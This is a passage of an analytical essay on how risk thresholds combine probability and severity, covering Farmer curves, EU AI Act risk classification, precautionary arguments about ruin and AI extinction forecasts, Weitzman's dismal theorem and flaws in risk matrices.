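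Farmer's first version of the line kept p·x constant, where p is the probability of a release and x is its size. This is the expected-harm rule. The version he proposed for use kept p^0.66·x constant instead, so a release ten times as large had to be about 33 times rarer.

Even this moderate weighting changes the order of the three AI systems. With deaths in place of radioactivity, the scores are about 23 for B, 2.9 for C and 2.5 for A. A, which has the most expected deaths, falls from first place to last. Weighting by p·N² produces the same order but puts B much further ahead, with scores of 10,000 for B, 36 for C and 8 for A.

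Farmer's formula gives extra weight by changing the probability, whereas p·N² changes the severity. Making an accident ten times rarer cuts its score to a tenth under p·N², but only to about a fifth under Farmer's formula. Momal points out that the extra weight in Farmer's formula therefore grows as an accident becomes rarer. Farmer's score is about 100 times the expected harm at a probability of one in a million and 1,000 times at one in a billion. Momal finds this surprising but logical, because a lower probability always means a lower score.

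Adding up Farmer scores is also a problem because splitting one scenario into ten equally likely variants would more than double the total, without any change to the system.

To find out whether safety professionals share Farmer's view, Momal surveyed colleagues at IRSN, a French nuclear safety institute. Momal asked them how far the probability of an accident would have to fall for the risk to fall by a factor of 2, 3, 5 or 10. Someone who judged by expected harm would answer with the same factor. At most 30 percent of the 37 respondents did so every time. Most of the others wanted the probability to fall by more, and the extra weight their answers implied was greater for a major accident than for a less severe one.

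This is weak evidence for any particular weighting. The sample was small, respondents found the questions extremely difficult, and many seemed to apply a formula as if they were taking a test. Some of those who gave the same factor as the question wrote that "Risk is probability". Each question held severity fixed, so their answers were consistent with expected harm, but the reason they gave left out severity.

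Regulators have not always favoured giving extra weight to large accidents. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, wrote *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* for inspectors of sites with major accident hazards, and has since withdrawn it. The guidance cited research that questioned explicit mathematical weighting against large accidents. HSE's screening tools calculated both an older risk index and expected deaths, and in the guidance HSE told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths.

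The slope of a criterion line can also mislead readers about the values it expresses. *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria* shows that a line steeper than −1, which people often call "risk averse", expresses a weaker attitude than risk aversion in decision theory. A curved line expresses the same attitude if it is steeper than −1 throughout.

### Three readings of the EU AI Act

Gasiola and colleagues set out three ways to read the word "combination" in the EU AI Act's definition of risk.

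The simplest rule uses expected harm: a system would be high-risk if Σ P(E)·s(E) exceeded some threshold. Gasiola and colleagues consider this insufficient, partly because it can miss rare extreme harms and partly because the Act's rules also depend on a system's purpose. For instance, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or security purposes, even though the interference with workers' rights may be just as serious in those cases.

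Gasiola and colleagues call another reading a "balancing analysis". It starts from the expected harm of an unregulated system and the benefits of its purpose, then considers how much regulation would reduce the harm and what it would cost companies and authorities. The system goes into the lowest risk class that keeps the overall balance acceptable. This reading leaves open how to weigh a loss of privacy against a company's expenses. They acknowledge that the choice of method is political.

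The remaining reading gives priority to either severity or probability. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first, and they recommend combining this approach with the balancing analysis. They also cite legal literature that treats probability as secondary when someone interferes with fundamental rights. On their account, harm to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose. A very low probability of such harm might still move the system from the prohibited class to the high-risk class.

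### The case for a severity-first Act

Gasiola and colleagues base their argument on how the Act sorts AI systems. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, and Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment and law enforcement. In their three-class reading, most other systems face no mandatory requirements. General-purpose models come under separate rules based on their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

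Gasiola and colleagues' main example from Article 5 is the ban on police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition. The ban has exceptions, but none depends on showing that harm is improbable, so they conclude that the ban is based only on severity. However, a camera that scans every passer-by is almost certain to interfere with privacy whenever it is in use, so an expected-harm rule could lead to the same ban. A ban on a practice that rarely causes harm would better support their conclusion.

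Other bans in Article 5 do mention probability. One covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and cause, or are "reasonably likely to cause", significant harm. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the likelihood test as a second step after an assessment of severity. But the wording sets two fixed conditions, so the order in which they are assessed doesn't change the result.

Article 5 now prohibits ten practices, up from eight. The two new bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the 2026 amendments to the Act.

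The choice of uses in Annex III can also be explained in more than one way. Gasiola and colleagues argue that it lists only uses with severe effects, which suggests that lawmakers considered severity first. Lawmakers could equally have chosen these uses because harm is common or affects many people. To add a use to the list, the Commission has to show that its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and the Act defines risk to include probability.

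Gasiola and colleagues end their argument with the exemption in Article 6(3), under which a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm". They see this as the second stage of a severity-first rule, in which a low probability of harm can take a system off the list.

The text of the exemption, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, is more specific. It applies if a system meets any of these conditions:

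- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption at all.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these conditions are exhaustive, and there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. Data Protection Report's legal commentary *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) also interprets the guidelines as ruling out a general exemption for low-risk systems. A company could not avoid high-risk classification just by showing that its recruitment software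 was very unlikely to harm anyone.

In the guidelines' examples, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. A system that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" to a human assessor probably would not, because the labels could affect the decision. The conditions concern the system's role in a decision. A minor role may make harm less likely, less severe or both, but the company does not have to estimate either.

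If the Commission is right, "severity-first" may describe how lawmakers drew up the lists, but it does not describe how companies apply the exemption. But the guidelines are still a draft and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Risk hacking in classification

Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies could use risk hacking, such as choosing a favourable definition of probability, to put their systems in a lower class than they belong in. Under the Commission's interpretation, choosing such a definition would not secure the Article 6(3) exemption, because a low probability would not be enough to qualify.

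Companies assess for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), so they have an incentive to describe a task as narrow or preparatory. In its draft, the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly and treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. A company therefore could not exempt a hiring tool by dividing it into parts that each looked harmless. The Commission also warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing promotes them. Companies that claim the exemption have to document their reasons and register the system.

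Probability still matters for systems that stay in the high-risk class, because their providers have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) observed that the draft law did not specify how to estimate risks, so providers would have to rely on existing techniques. A provider could therefore still choose a favourable definition of probability at this stage.

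Nobody knows yet how often companies will misuse either kind of discretion. The 2026 amendments postponed the obligations for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

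## Whether severe harms should trigger action at any probability

The severity cut-off is the only rule compared above that never uses likelihood. The argument for applying such a rule to the worst harms, such as human extinction, is that some harms are irreversible or end every later chance to recover, that nobody can reliably estimate how probable these harms are, and that severity should decide when the probability is unknown.

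Arguments of this kind are usually called the precautionary principle, which has mild and strong versions. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a much stronger version. It requires supporters of an action that might severely harm health or the environment worldwide to show with near-certainty that the action is safe.

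### Ruin

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to ruin, a total and irreversible loss that spreads through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms. They illustrate ruin with a gambler who has lost everything and cannot keep playing, however good the next bets would have been.

One of their arguments is that small chances of ruin accumulate, just as small chances of harm do over many uses of a chatbot. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin may look reasonable if taken once, but after 50,000 such actions the chance of ruin is 99.3 percent. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

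This conclusion holds only if people keep taking the risk and the risk does not shrink quickly. If the chance of ruin started at 1 in 10,000 and halved each time, the total could never exceed 1 in 5,000. Taleb and colleagues would answer that whatever makes the first gamble reasonable also makes the next one reasonable. That is a good reply to someone who judges each gamble separately, but a regulator could instead cap the total risk over many gambles, which is a limit on probability.

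Their other argument is that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts, so the total harm from a permanent loss is infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

If ruin is treated as infinitely bad, all risks of ruin count the same. A 1 in 10 chance of extinction and a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance both have an infinite expected harm, so the rule cannot favour the safer option. Taleb and colleagues avoid this result by treating some probabilities as practically zero. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, and that a rise in the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not much of a worry. This is sensible, but it adds a likelihood cut-off to a rule that was meant to apply at any probability. It is also doubtful that extinction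 is infinitely bad, since humanity would probably not have lasted forever anyway. A very large finite loss would still justify great caution, but how much would depend on its probability.

The principle also requires deciding which harms could amount to ruin. Taleb and colleagues exclude small-scale nuclear power, because the harm from an accident is local and well studied. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and reach most of the food supply. Supporters of these crops argue that they could reduce hunger, and Taleb and colleagues reply that safer remedies exist, such as turning less corn into fuel. However, the two sides dispute whether a modified crop could ruin the whole world's food supply, and deciding that it could requires some view of how likely the damage is to spread.

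### The dismal theorem

Infinity also appears in an economic argument about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of it in the future. The answer depends on how poor the future might be, since an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. If C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and y is its natural logarithm, the amount is

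E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here f(y) is the probability density of y, β is a discount for the passage of time, and η measures aversion to risk. When η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1 percent of today's level.

As losses grow, their probability falls while the value of an extra unit rises. If y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability falls fast enough to keep E[M] finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a "fat tail". The probability of an extreme loss then falls only as a power of y, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, so E[M] is infinite however many observations there are.

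To make the sum finite, Weitzman set a floor on consumption, below which civilisation ends. The floor depends on λ, which expresses how much consumption society would give up to reduce the chance of its own end. With η at 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption if λ is 100, and about 0.1 percent if λ is 1,000. E[M] grows without limit as λ does, a result called the "dismal theorem".

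To show that the problem might be real, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and added a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He roughly estimated that if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, there would be a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C.

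The economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain scenarios do not meet. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) explained that these conditions concern both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. For example, the expected loss is finite if the probability of extreme losses falls fast enough. Weitzman had already noted that the problem disappears when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. This exception would cover a fault that can affect only one small part of an economy.

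A critic might also rule out infinite values. Weitzman replied that this replaces infinity with a large number that depends on an arbitrary choice. For instance, lowering the assumed floor on consumption from 1 percent of today's level to 0.1 percent raises the weight on the worst outcome from 10,000 to a million, and no data can determine which floor is right. Weitzman (2011) later said he was much more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its exact form.

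Those ideas give a good reason to distrust an expected-harm total that leaves out extreme outcomes. They do not support acting at any probability, because the theorem depends on how fast probability falls as losses grow. A fat tail also does not settle how much to spend now. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus concluded that the answer depends on attitudes to risk, the probability of the event, and whether society can apply new knowledge to prevent it.

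### When the estimate itself may be wrong

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that extreme climate events could occur and that nobody should act as if their probabilities were known. Some experts do assign very small probabilities to catastrophes, but there is a general reason to doubt such estimates.

Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

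P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The report supplies P(X|A). The last two terms are the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed and the probability that it is flawed. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would then have a probability of 1 in 100, the result is

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of about one in a million.

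A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

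Physicists have made such a mistake in a safety assessment too. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in the United States, they estimated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw overall. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody could have observed anything else, since people exist only on planets that survived. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the risk was underestimated.

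According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. For the overall probability to be that low, the probability that the safety argument is mistaken and a disaster happens would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no argument made by fallible people could justify so much confidence.

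One objection to the formula is that uncertainty could just as well lower the probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They accept that an estimate close to 100 percent should come down for the same reason. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of research could be enough. They reply that independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the total in the example above falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. One analysis of the LHC used three arguments, with each later one covering the possibility that the earlier ones were wrong.

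The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust tiny probabilities, but it has almost no effect on moderate ones. It might change an estimate of 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Ord and colleagues then compare the probability it produces with a limit on expected deaths. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of the LHC destroying the Earth given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15 percent. They admit that there is very little basis for choosing a value for that chance. In the earlier example, changing that value from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cut the total probability to a tenth.

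### Forecasts of extinction from AI

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are not tiny, but they are hard to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI. Insurers can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

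That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among skilled forecasters. A quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero.

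A forecaster's record on other questions also does little to show whether their estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that showing which one was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare risks could therefore have an excellent record.

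They conclude that governments should not use these probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on openly released models, because a state owes its citizens an explanation they can assess. They instead recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk is negligible.

The philosopher Huw Price had already answered a similar objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but that there is no alternative to using them when a choice is unavoidable. Before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, nobody had run large trials of its launches. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. The engineers' estimate was rough, but ignoring it would not have given the managers a better one.

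Narayanan and Kapoor's essay claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how anyone can be confident about which policies increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also suggested that good policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

How much the forecasts' unreliability matters depends on the threshold. For a technology that might end humanity, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of about 1 in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. This compares the risk of a single flight with the risk of a whole technology, so the number means little. But both medians in the tournament are more than 30,000 times that rate, so the disagreement between the two groups would not change whether the risk exceeds such a low limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would still apply, because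 both estimates would still be guesses.

### Letting severity decide

An unknown probability is not in itself a reason to decide on severity alone. People who concentrate on the worst outcome often ignore even probabilities they know. In one experiment described in *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), people said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study that might cost them $20. The median was $1 for a 1 percent chance of the loss and $18 for a 99 percent chance. The probability made far less difference when the penalty was a painful electric shock.

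Small probabilities are particularly hard to tell apart. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Probability neglect can also lead to too little caution. When researchers told people that their chance of dying was 0.00000025 per car trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1.2 percent.

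This evidence does not refute the case for severity, because the participants knew the probabilities. Sunstein accepts that people might do well to focus on the worst case when they cannot assign probabilities. The usual rule for this is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin works only if some option has a better worst case than the others. Sunstein's best-known objection to strong forms of precaution is that they condemn every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, by Sunstein and Zeckhauser, gives the example of people who increase their risk by driving instead of flying. An AI company might cause a disaster by releasing a system, but withholding it might leave the world without a defence against a future pandemic. If the worst case is extinction either way, maximin gives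 no reason to prefer either choice.

Taleb and colleagues reply that new actions are riskier than familiar ones, because nature has a very long record of avoiding ruin and a new technology has none. They also warn against active measures to prevent a disaster, since these may create new dangers, and prefer to remove the cause of the threat. This reply is reasonable when the alternative to a new technology is an old practice that has proved safe, but less convincing when the existing situation includes a risk of ruin, such as nuclear war.

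A rule that ignores probability is also easy to exploit. In "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a much larger reward. If Pascal maximises expected value and thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger only has to promise more than a trillion times what is in the wallet. A regulator that acted on severity alone would be even easier to manipulate, because anyone could stop any project by claiming that it might end the world, and the regulator could not reject the claim as improbable.

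Price acknowledges the problem and answers that regulators should rely on the expertise of the people who raise a concern, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Both answers depend on likelihood. Price's principle is that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Like an expected-harm rule, this principle lowers the likelihood cut-off as severity rises, but it never removes the cut-off. Price therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether expert opinion is good evidence that the probability of an AI disaster is more than tiny.

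### The plausibility condition

A common way to exclude the mugger is to act only on scenarios with an identified causal path from the action to the harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a related criterion, that a harm be "plausible". Ord and colleagues use the idea to answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They argue that because there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel out.

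This version of the condition reintroduces probability, but only as a comparison. A regulator has to judge whether acting or not acting is more likely to lead to disaster, without assigning a number to either. Taleb and colleagues propose a similar test, in which analysts ask whether a system's connections would let harm spread worldwide. They describe this as using probability theory "without computing probabilities".

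A scenario can have a causal path and still be extremely improbable. If it needs ten independent steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, its probability is 1 in 10 billion, even though an analyst can describe every step. A regulator who rejected this scenario as implausible would be applying an unstated likelihood cut-off. Accepting it would mean accepting many others, since an imaginative analyst can describe a causal path to almost any disaster.

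Requiring a causal path can also exclude real dangers. Before Castle Bravo, the designers had not identified the lithium reaction that made the explosion so large, so a warning about an unexpectedly large blast would have failed this requirement. Experts are least able to describe a causal path when a technology is new, which is also when their estimates are least reliable. A safer rule would require a causal path before stopping a project but not before investigating it.

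### Investigating and stopping

The case for acting on severity alone is strongest when deciding whether to investigate. An investigation has a limited cost and is partly meant to estimate the missing probability. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves further study, whereas the same chance of a house fire does not. The first risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A regulator that demanded a reliable probability estimate before investigating such a harm might never obtain one.

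The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar case for AI in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argues that even a 1 percent chance that humanity will, within a decade, develop a technology it might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open what form the precautions should take. A commenter objected that researchers cannot usefully study the safety of a technology that does not yet exist. Pointing to the severity of the harm does not answer this objection, because the value of research also depends on whether its results could change a decision.

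Stopping a project usually has greater downsides than studying it, and these can include deaths. Suppose that delaying an AI system for a year would cause 10,000 deaths by postponing new medicines, but would remove a risk of killing all 8 billion people. Judged by expected deaths, the delay is worthwhile if that risk is above 1 in 800,000. The developer does not need a precise estimate to apply this rule. If all credible estimates were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the harm would be severe enough that every estimate would favour delay. If they ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10, the decision would depend on which estimates deserved more weight.

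The case for delay is stronger when the harm would be irreversible, as extinction would be, because a developer can later end a pause. However, the calculation assumes that the delay removes the risk. If a less careful developer would release a similar system in the meantime, the delay might leave the risk unchanged or increase it, however severe the harm.

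## Risk matrices and why they misrank

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood on one axis and levels of severity on the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour determines the response. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article for petroleum engineers, describes the usual scheme, in which green risks are acceptable, staff should monitor yellow risks and reduce them if possible, and they must reduce red risks. The edge of the red area is therefore a harm threshold. Most companies in the oil industry use five levels on each axis, while the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives a typical range of three to eight.

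Many matrices also have a score in each cell. Assessors usually calculate it by numbering the likelihood and severity levels and multiplying the two numbers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, describes one such matrix with levels from 1 to 5, where a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 4 scores 12. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, remarks that people would not multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that multiplication seems plausible once numbers replace them.

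Even the rule for calculating the scores can be unclear. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and severity at 0.6. The paper describes the scores as products, but they are sums. An "almost certain" and "catastrophic" risk scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. Multiplying the weighted levels would have scaled every score by the same factor, so the weights would not have affected the ranking.

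### Cox's objections

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. One reason is that very different risks get the same rating. In an example from the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, the top severity level covers all losses above $20 million, so a $50 billion loss, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil well blowout, would get the same severity level as a loss just over $20 million.

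A matrix can also give the smaller risk the higher rating. Krisper retells an example in which Cox and colleagues applied a US military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency level, but the standard classes the one-ounce spills as negligible in severity, so it rates the first leak medium and the second high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

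These errors become systematic when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Cox demonstrated this with a grid that has two levels on each axis. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and that the cut between the levels is at 0.5. A risk is high if it is above the cut on both axes, low if it is above the cut on neither, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that all the risks lie on the line

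likelihood = 0.75 − severity

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| D | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The product is 0.125 when severity is 0.25 or 0.5, and higher in between. The low cell covers that stretch of the line, so every low risk has a product of at least 0.125, while every medium risk, whether frequent and mild or rare and severe, falls below that. A company that dealt with medium risks before low ones would get the order wrong every time. If the risks were spread evenly along the line and the company tossed a coin between risks with the same rating, it would rank a random pair correctly only 28 percent of the time.

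Severe harms from AI systems are plausibly less frequent than minor ones. Chatbots often make small factual errors but would very rarely help someone kill many people. Developers put their strongest safeguards on the worst harms, and they would probably withdraw a product that often caused severe ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) similarly argue in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that risk management in general makes hazards with serious consequences less frequent.

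A negative correlation between frequency and severity does not always make a risk matrix worse than chance. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread in Canada. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, although its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. It misranked risks only when the researchers added invented data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice. The test was fairly easy, since the researchers had assigned the severity values themselves, as round powers of ten.

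### Conditions for consistent colours

Cox also worked out which ways of colouring a matrix avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post about the proof, explains his three conditions, which measure risk as likelihood times severity:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell.
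- Between-ness: a risk that grows in both likelihood and severity cannot pass from green to red without crossing another colour.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as a grid allows. Cox enforces this only for red and green.

Under weak consistency, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. A line joining risks with equal products of likelihood and severity slopes downwards, so it would cut across the shared edge. Part of the green cell would then lie above the line and part of the red cell below it, making some green risks larger than some red ones. Red also cannot appear in the row for the lowest likelihood or the column for the lowest severity, because every cell there contains risks close to zero.

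Together, the three conditions require every cell in that row and that column to be green, and they rule out red in the next row and column. A matrix with three levels on each axis and three colours can then be coloured in only one way, with one red cell in the top corner, three yellow cells and five green ones.

This result is awkward for catastrophic harms, because the least likely ones are always green, however severe they are. An assessor who objects can divide the lowest likelihood level into finer ones or stop measuring risk as likelihood times severity. Colouring the corner cell red without either change would make the matrix inconsistent.

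### Arbitrary scores and boundaries

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel (2014, summarised in JPT) examined 30 oil and gas papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice. In most of them, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. A higher number meant a greater risk in 25 of the papers and a smaller risk in the other five.

Reversing the numbers on a risk matrix's scales can change the ranking. Suppose risk A has likelihood 4 and severity 2 on scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, and risk B has 3 for both. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives A a score of 8 and B a score of 9, so B ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst level instead, A's levels become 2 and 4 and B's stay the same. The scores are still 8 and 9, but a lower score is now worse, so A ranks as worse. *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, in Oil IT Journal, reports a drilling example that Bratvold presented,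 in which reversing the scale changed whether "severe losses" took priority over preventing a blowout.

Thomas and colleagues also found that small changes to the boundaries between levels could reorder the risks. The standards that recommend matrices offer no established rules for choosing these boundaries.

### What people mean by "unlikely"

When the levels are words, assessors may also disagree about where a risk belongs. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by phrases such as "unlikely". The participants' ranges overlapped with the official ranges for those phrases by 32 percent on average, and by 66 percent when the official numbers appeared in brackets after the phrase. Of the four phrases tested, participants were least consistent about "unlikely".

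Putting the definitions in a separate table helps little. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened such a table only one time in eight. Official definitions also differ. "Likely" means 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66 to 100 percent at the UN's climate panel and 60 to 90 percent at NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which some people reversed the intended order of the terms.

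Wintle and colleagues note that people interpret vague probability words differently depending on how severe the outcome is. An assessor might therefore choose a different likelihood level for a deadly harm than for an equally probable mild one, so the matrix would count severity on both axes. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009) found other distortions in matrices from industry, where assessors tended to choose likelihoods near the middle of the scale and to exaggerate consequences.

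People also misjudge the distance between levels. Europe's avalanche scale has five levels, and the danger is meant to rise exponentially from one to the next. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) asked users in Scotland how likely a person crossing a steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. The average answers were about 9, 24, 46, 66 and 84 percent, which is almost a straight line. Only 11 percent of users gave answers that rose by more at each step. Professional forecasters did not read the scale as exponential either.

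Better labels can reduce this problem. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested matrices in which each level was five times the one before. People who saw the levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 correctly answered 10.4 of 18 questions comparing risks on average, compared with 7.6 for those who saw them labelled 1 to 5.

### The case for matrices

The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices, arguing that filling them in prompts discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself. Talbot adds that matrices direct attention to the highest risks and present complex data concisely. Practitioners responding to Bratvold's talk similarly said that matrices communicate well despite their flaws.

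The experiments only partly support this. In the first of Sutherland and colleagues' two studies, people who saw a standard matrix did not compare risks significantly better than those who read a short text. In the second, the matrix group did better than the text group on an overall score that included simpler questions. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the studies, also found that people preferred changes that moved a risk into a cell of another colour. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A company might therefore spend its budget moving a risk just across a boundary when the same money could reduce risk more elsewhere.

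Julian Talbot replies that Cox's criticisms concern poorly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. The second point is fair, and more levels allow finer distinctions. But the fuel leak example used a larger military matrix, and the rule against red and green cells sharing an edge applies to grids of any size.

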